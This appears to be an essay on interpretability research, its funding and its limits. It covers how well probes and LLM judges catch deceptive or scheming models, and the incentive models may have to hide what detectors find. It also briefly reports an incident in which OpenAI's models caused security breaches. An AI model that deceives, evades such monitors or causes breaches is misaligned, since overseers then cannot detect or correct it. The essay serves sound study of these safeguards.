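Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of personal opinion. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values. Each value gives a little information, and the programmer may draw the wrong conclusion. A debugger shows the whole state of the program and can expose assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Such a full view would matter most for a scheming model, whose behaviour may look exactly like an honest model's.

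Gao also argues that developers can't tell when a safety method will stop working on future models without knowing why it works. That knowledge would give them a better chance of seeing which changes to the model would break the method.

Progress towards this goal has been limited. In 2022, researchers used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be simple inside, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Gao also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

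One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Another commenter accepts that full understanding might take ten years and a lot of help from AI, but thinks it is worth pursuing because nearer-term methods are limited by the incentive they give models to hide what the methods detect.

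Cammarata's essay on neurons has revived interest in understanding models in detail, but this has again met strong objections. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

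A team's source of money does not predict whether it pursues the ambitious goal. DeepMind's team gave up that goal while funded by Google, but Gao pursued it at OpenAI, which is just as commercial. Goodfire depends on venture capital, yet it employs Cammarata and publishes Bushnaq's work on weights, an approach that Gao considers promising. But all three organisations are companies, so the comparison can't show what the same researchers would do with public or charitable money.

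### Doubts that don't depend on who pays

If interpretability research can't deliver safety, it matters much less whether customers divert it from that goal. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie made an early version of the case that it can't in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Ségerie's complaints included never having seen anyone in industry use a well-known method for highlighting the important parts of an image. Google and Rakuten now use probes, which weakens the general complaint that industry doesn't use interpretability.

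Ségerie's other objections have held up better. One is that interpretability mostly explains behaviour after the event and has predicted little about future systems. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a debate with Bushnaq, Ségerie adds that examining random parts of a model would not rule out deception. Researchers would have to list every type of feature, and nobody has properly specified how to do that. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* replies that Ségerie generalises too far, from doubts about full reverse-engineering to doubts about any use of a model's internals. It also argues that some very speculative research deserves funding even without a clear route to impact.

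Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) and recommend spending less on the field. They argue that nobody could compress a terabyte-sized model into a paragraph, about a billion times smaller, without losing the unusual cases where risks often arise. They also describe findings that did not hold up. In 2021, for example, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one concept, but it responded to different sentences in another dataset.

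The compression argument is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but a weaker one to seeking a limited explanation. An engineer who wants to know why a model answers in Russian doesn't need to understand how it writes poetry. The claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also looks too strong now that developers use probes in products and have used a model's internals to help repair faults. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and use them to control a model. Probes and steering work in much the same way, so the criticism doesn't apply to a large part of the commercial field.

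In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that neither interpretability nor testing from the outside is likely to detect deception in a superintelligent model with high reliability. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because it may catch things the others miss.

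Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of deceptive actions and a probe misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 5%. If the probe catches only what the judge already catches, they still miss 10%. Cutting the misses to 0.1% would take seven such probes with completely unrelated mistakes:

$$0.1 \times 0.5^7 \approx 0.0008.$$

Probes that read the same activations would probably share many mistakes, so seven probes would not be enough in practice. A customer filtering abuse might pay to halve the misses, but that improvement would be too small for anyone relying on the system to stop a catastrophe.

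In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replies that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. Nanda adds that many individually harmless parts might combine in unexpected ways.

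Nanda was more hopeful about partial understanding in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He described the aim as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and combining this with other methods. Companies could plausibly sell tools of that quality, which would be useful for safety as long as nobody treated their results as proof that a model is safe.

### What commerce adds

Customers bring problems that researchers might not have chosen. Nanda and colleagues cite Rakuten's filter, where sparse-autoencoder features outperformed raw activations, as an interesting counterpoint to their own negative findings. They also say that applied projects teach researchers a lot about how interpretability works in practice.

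Commercial money also pays for researchers and for experiments on large models. Some of these researchers would have done similar work elsewhere, so not all of Goodfire's output is a net gain. But few charities or universities could have matched the $207 million it raised. If Goodfire gives safety researchers the grants and cheaper access to Silico that it has promised, its customers will also be subsidising safety research.

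The Hugging Face incident shows a limit to relying on customer demand. OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire after OpenAI's models had caused security breaches, too late for better tools to prevent them. Henry points out that, by DeepMind's account, most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents in complex environments and write long chains of reasoning. The incident involved this kind of behaviour, and customers had not created enough demand for tools that could handle it before the breaches happened.

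Customers mostly pay for the parts of a safety goal that also meet their own needs. The table lists the known or likely buyers for each application and the work they have little reason to fund.

| Application | Buyer or funder | Safety goal it can serve | What remains largely unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters built on probes | Google, for its own models; Rakuten | Blocking requests for help with attacks | Testing probes on models that try to evade them |
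| Steering | Ember's former users; developers' own teams | Making a model less aware that it is in a test | Checking that steering hasn't caused the behaviour it reveals |
| Tracing faults to training data | Developers who train or adapt models | Finding harmful lessons before a model learns them | Outside checks on private training data |
| Training on internal signals | Probably firms that adapt open models | Reducing false statements and cheating | Keeping separate detectors that training hasn't spoiled |
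| Audits | Developers; donors, in the case of Transluce | Finding deception and hidden goals | Auditors free of conflicts of interest who can publish what they find about internal models |
| Scientific discovery | Prima Mente and other science companies | None directly | Adapting the methods to find what language models conceal |
| Full understanding | Investors and AI companies; no clear customer | Showing that a model has no hidden goals | Long projects that may produce nothing to sell |
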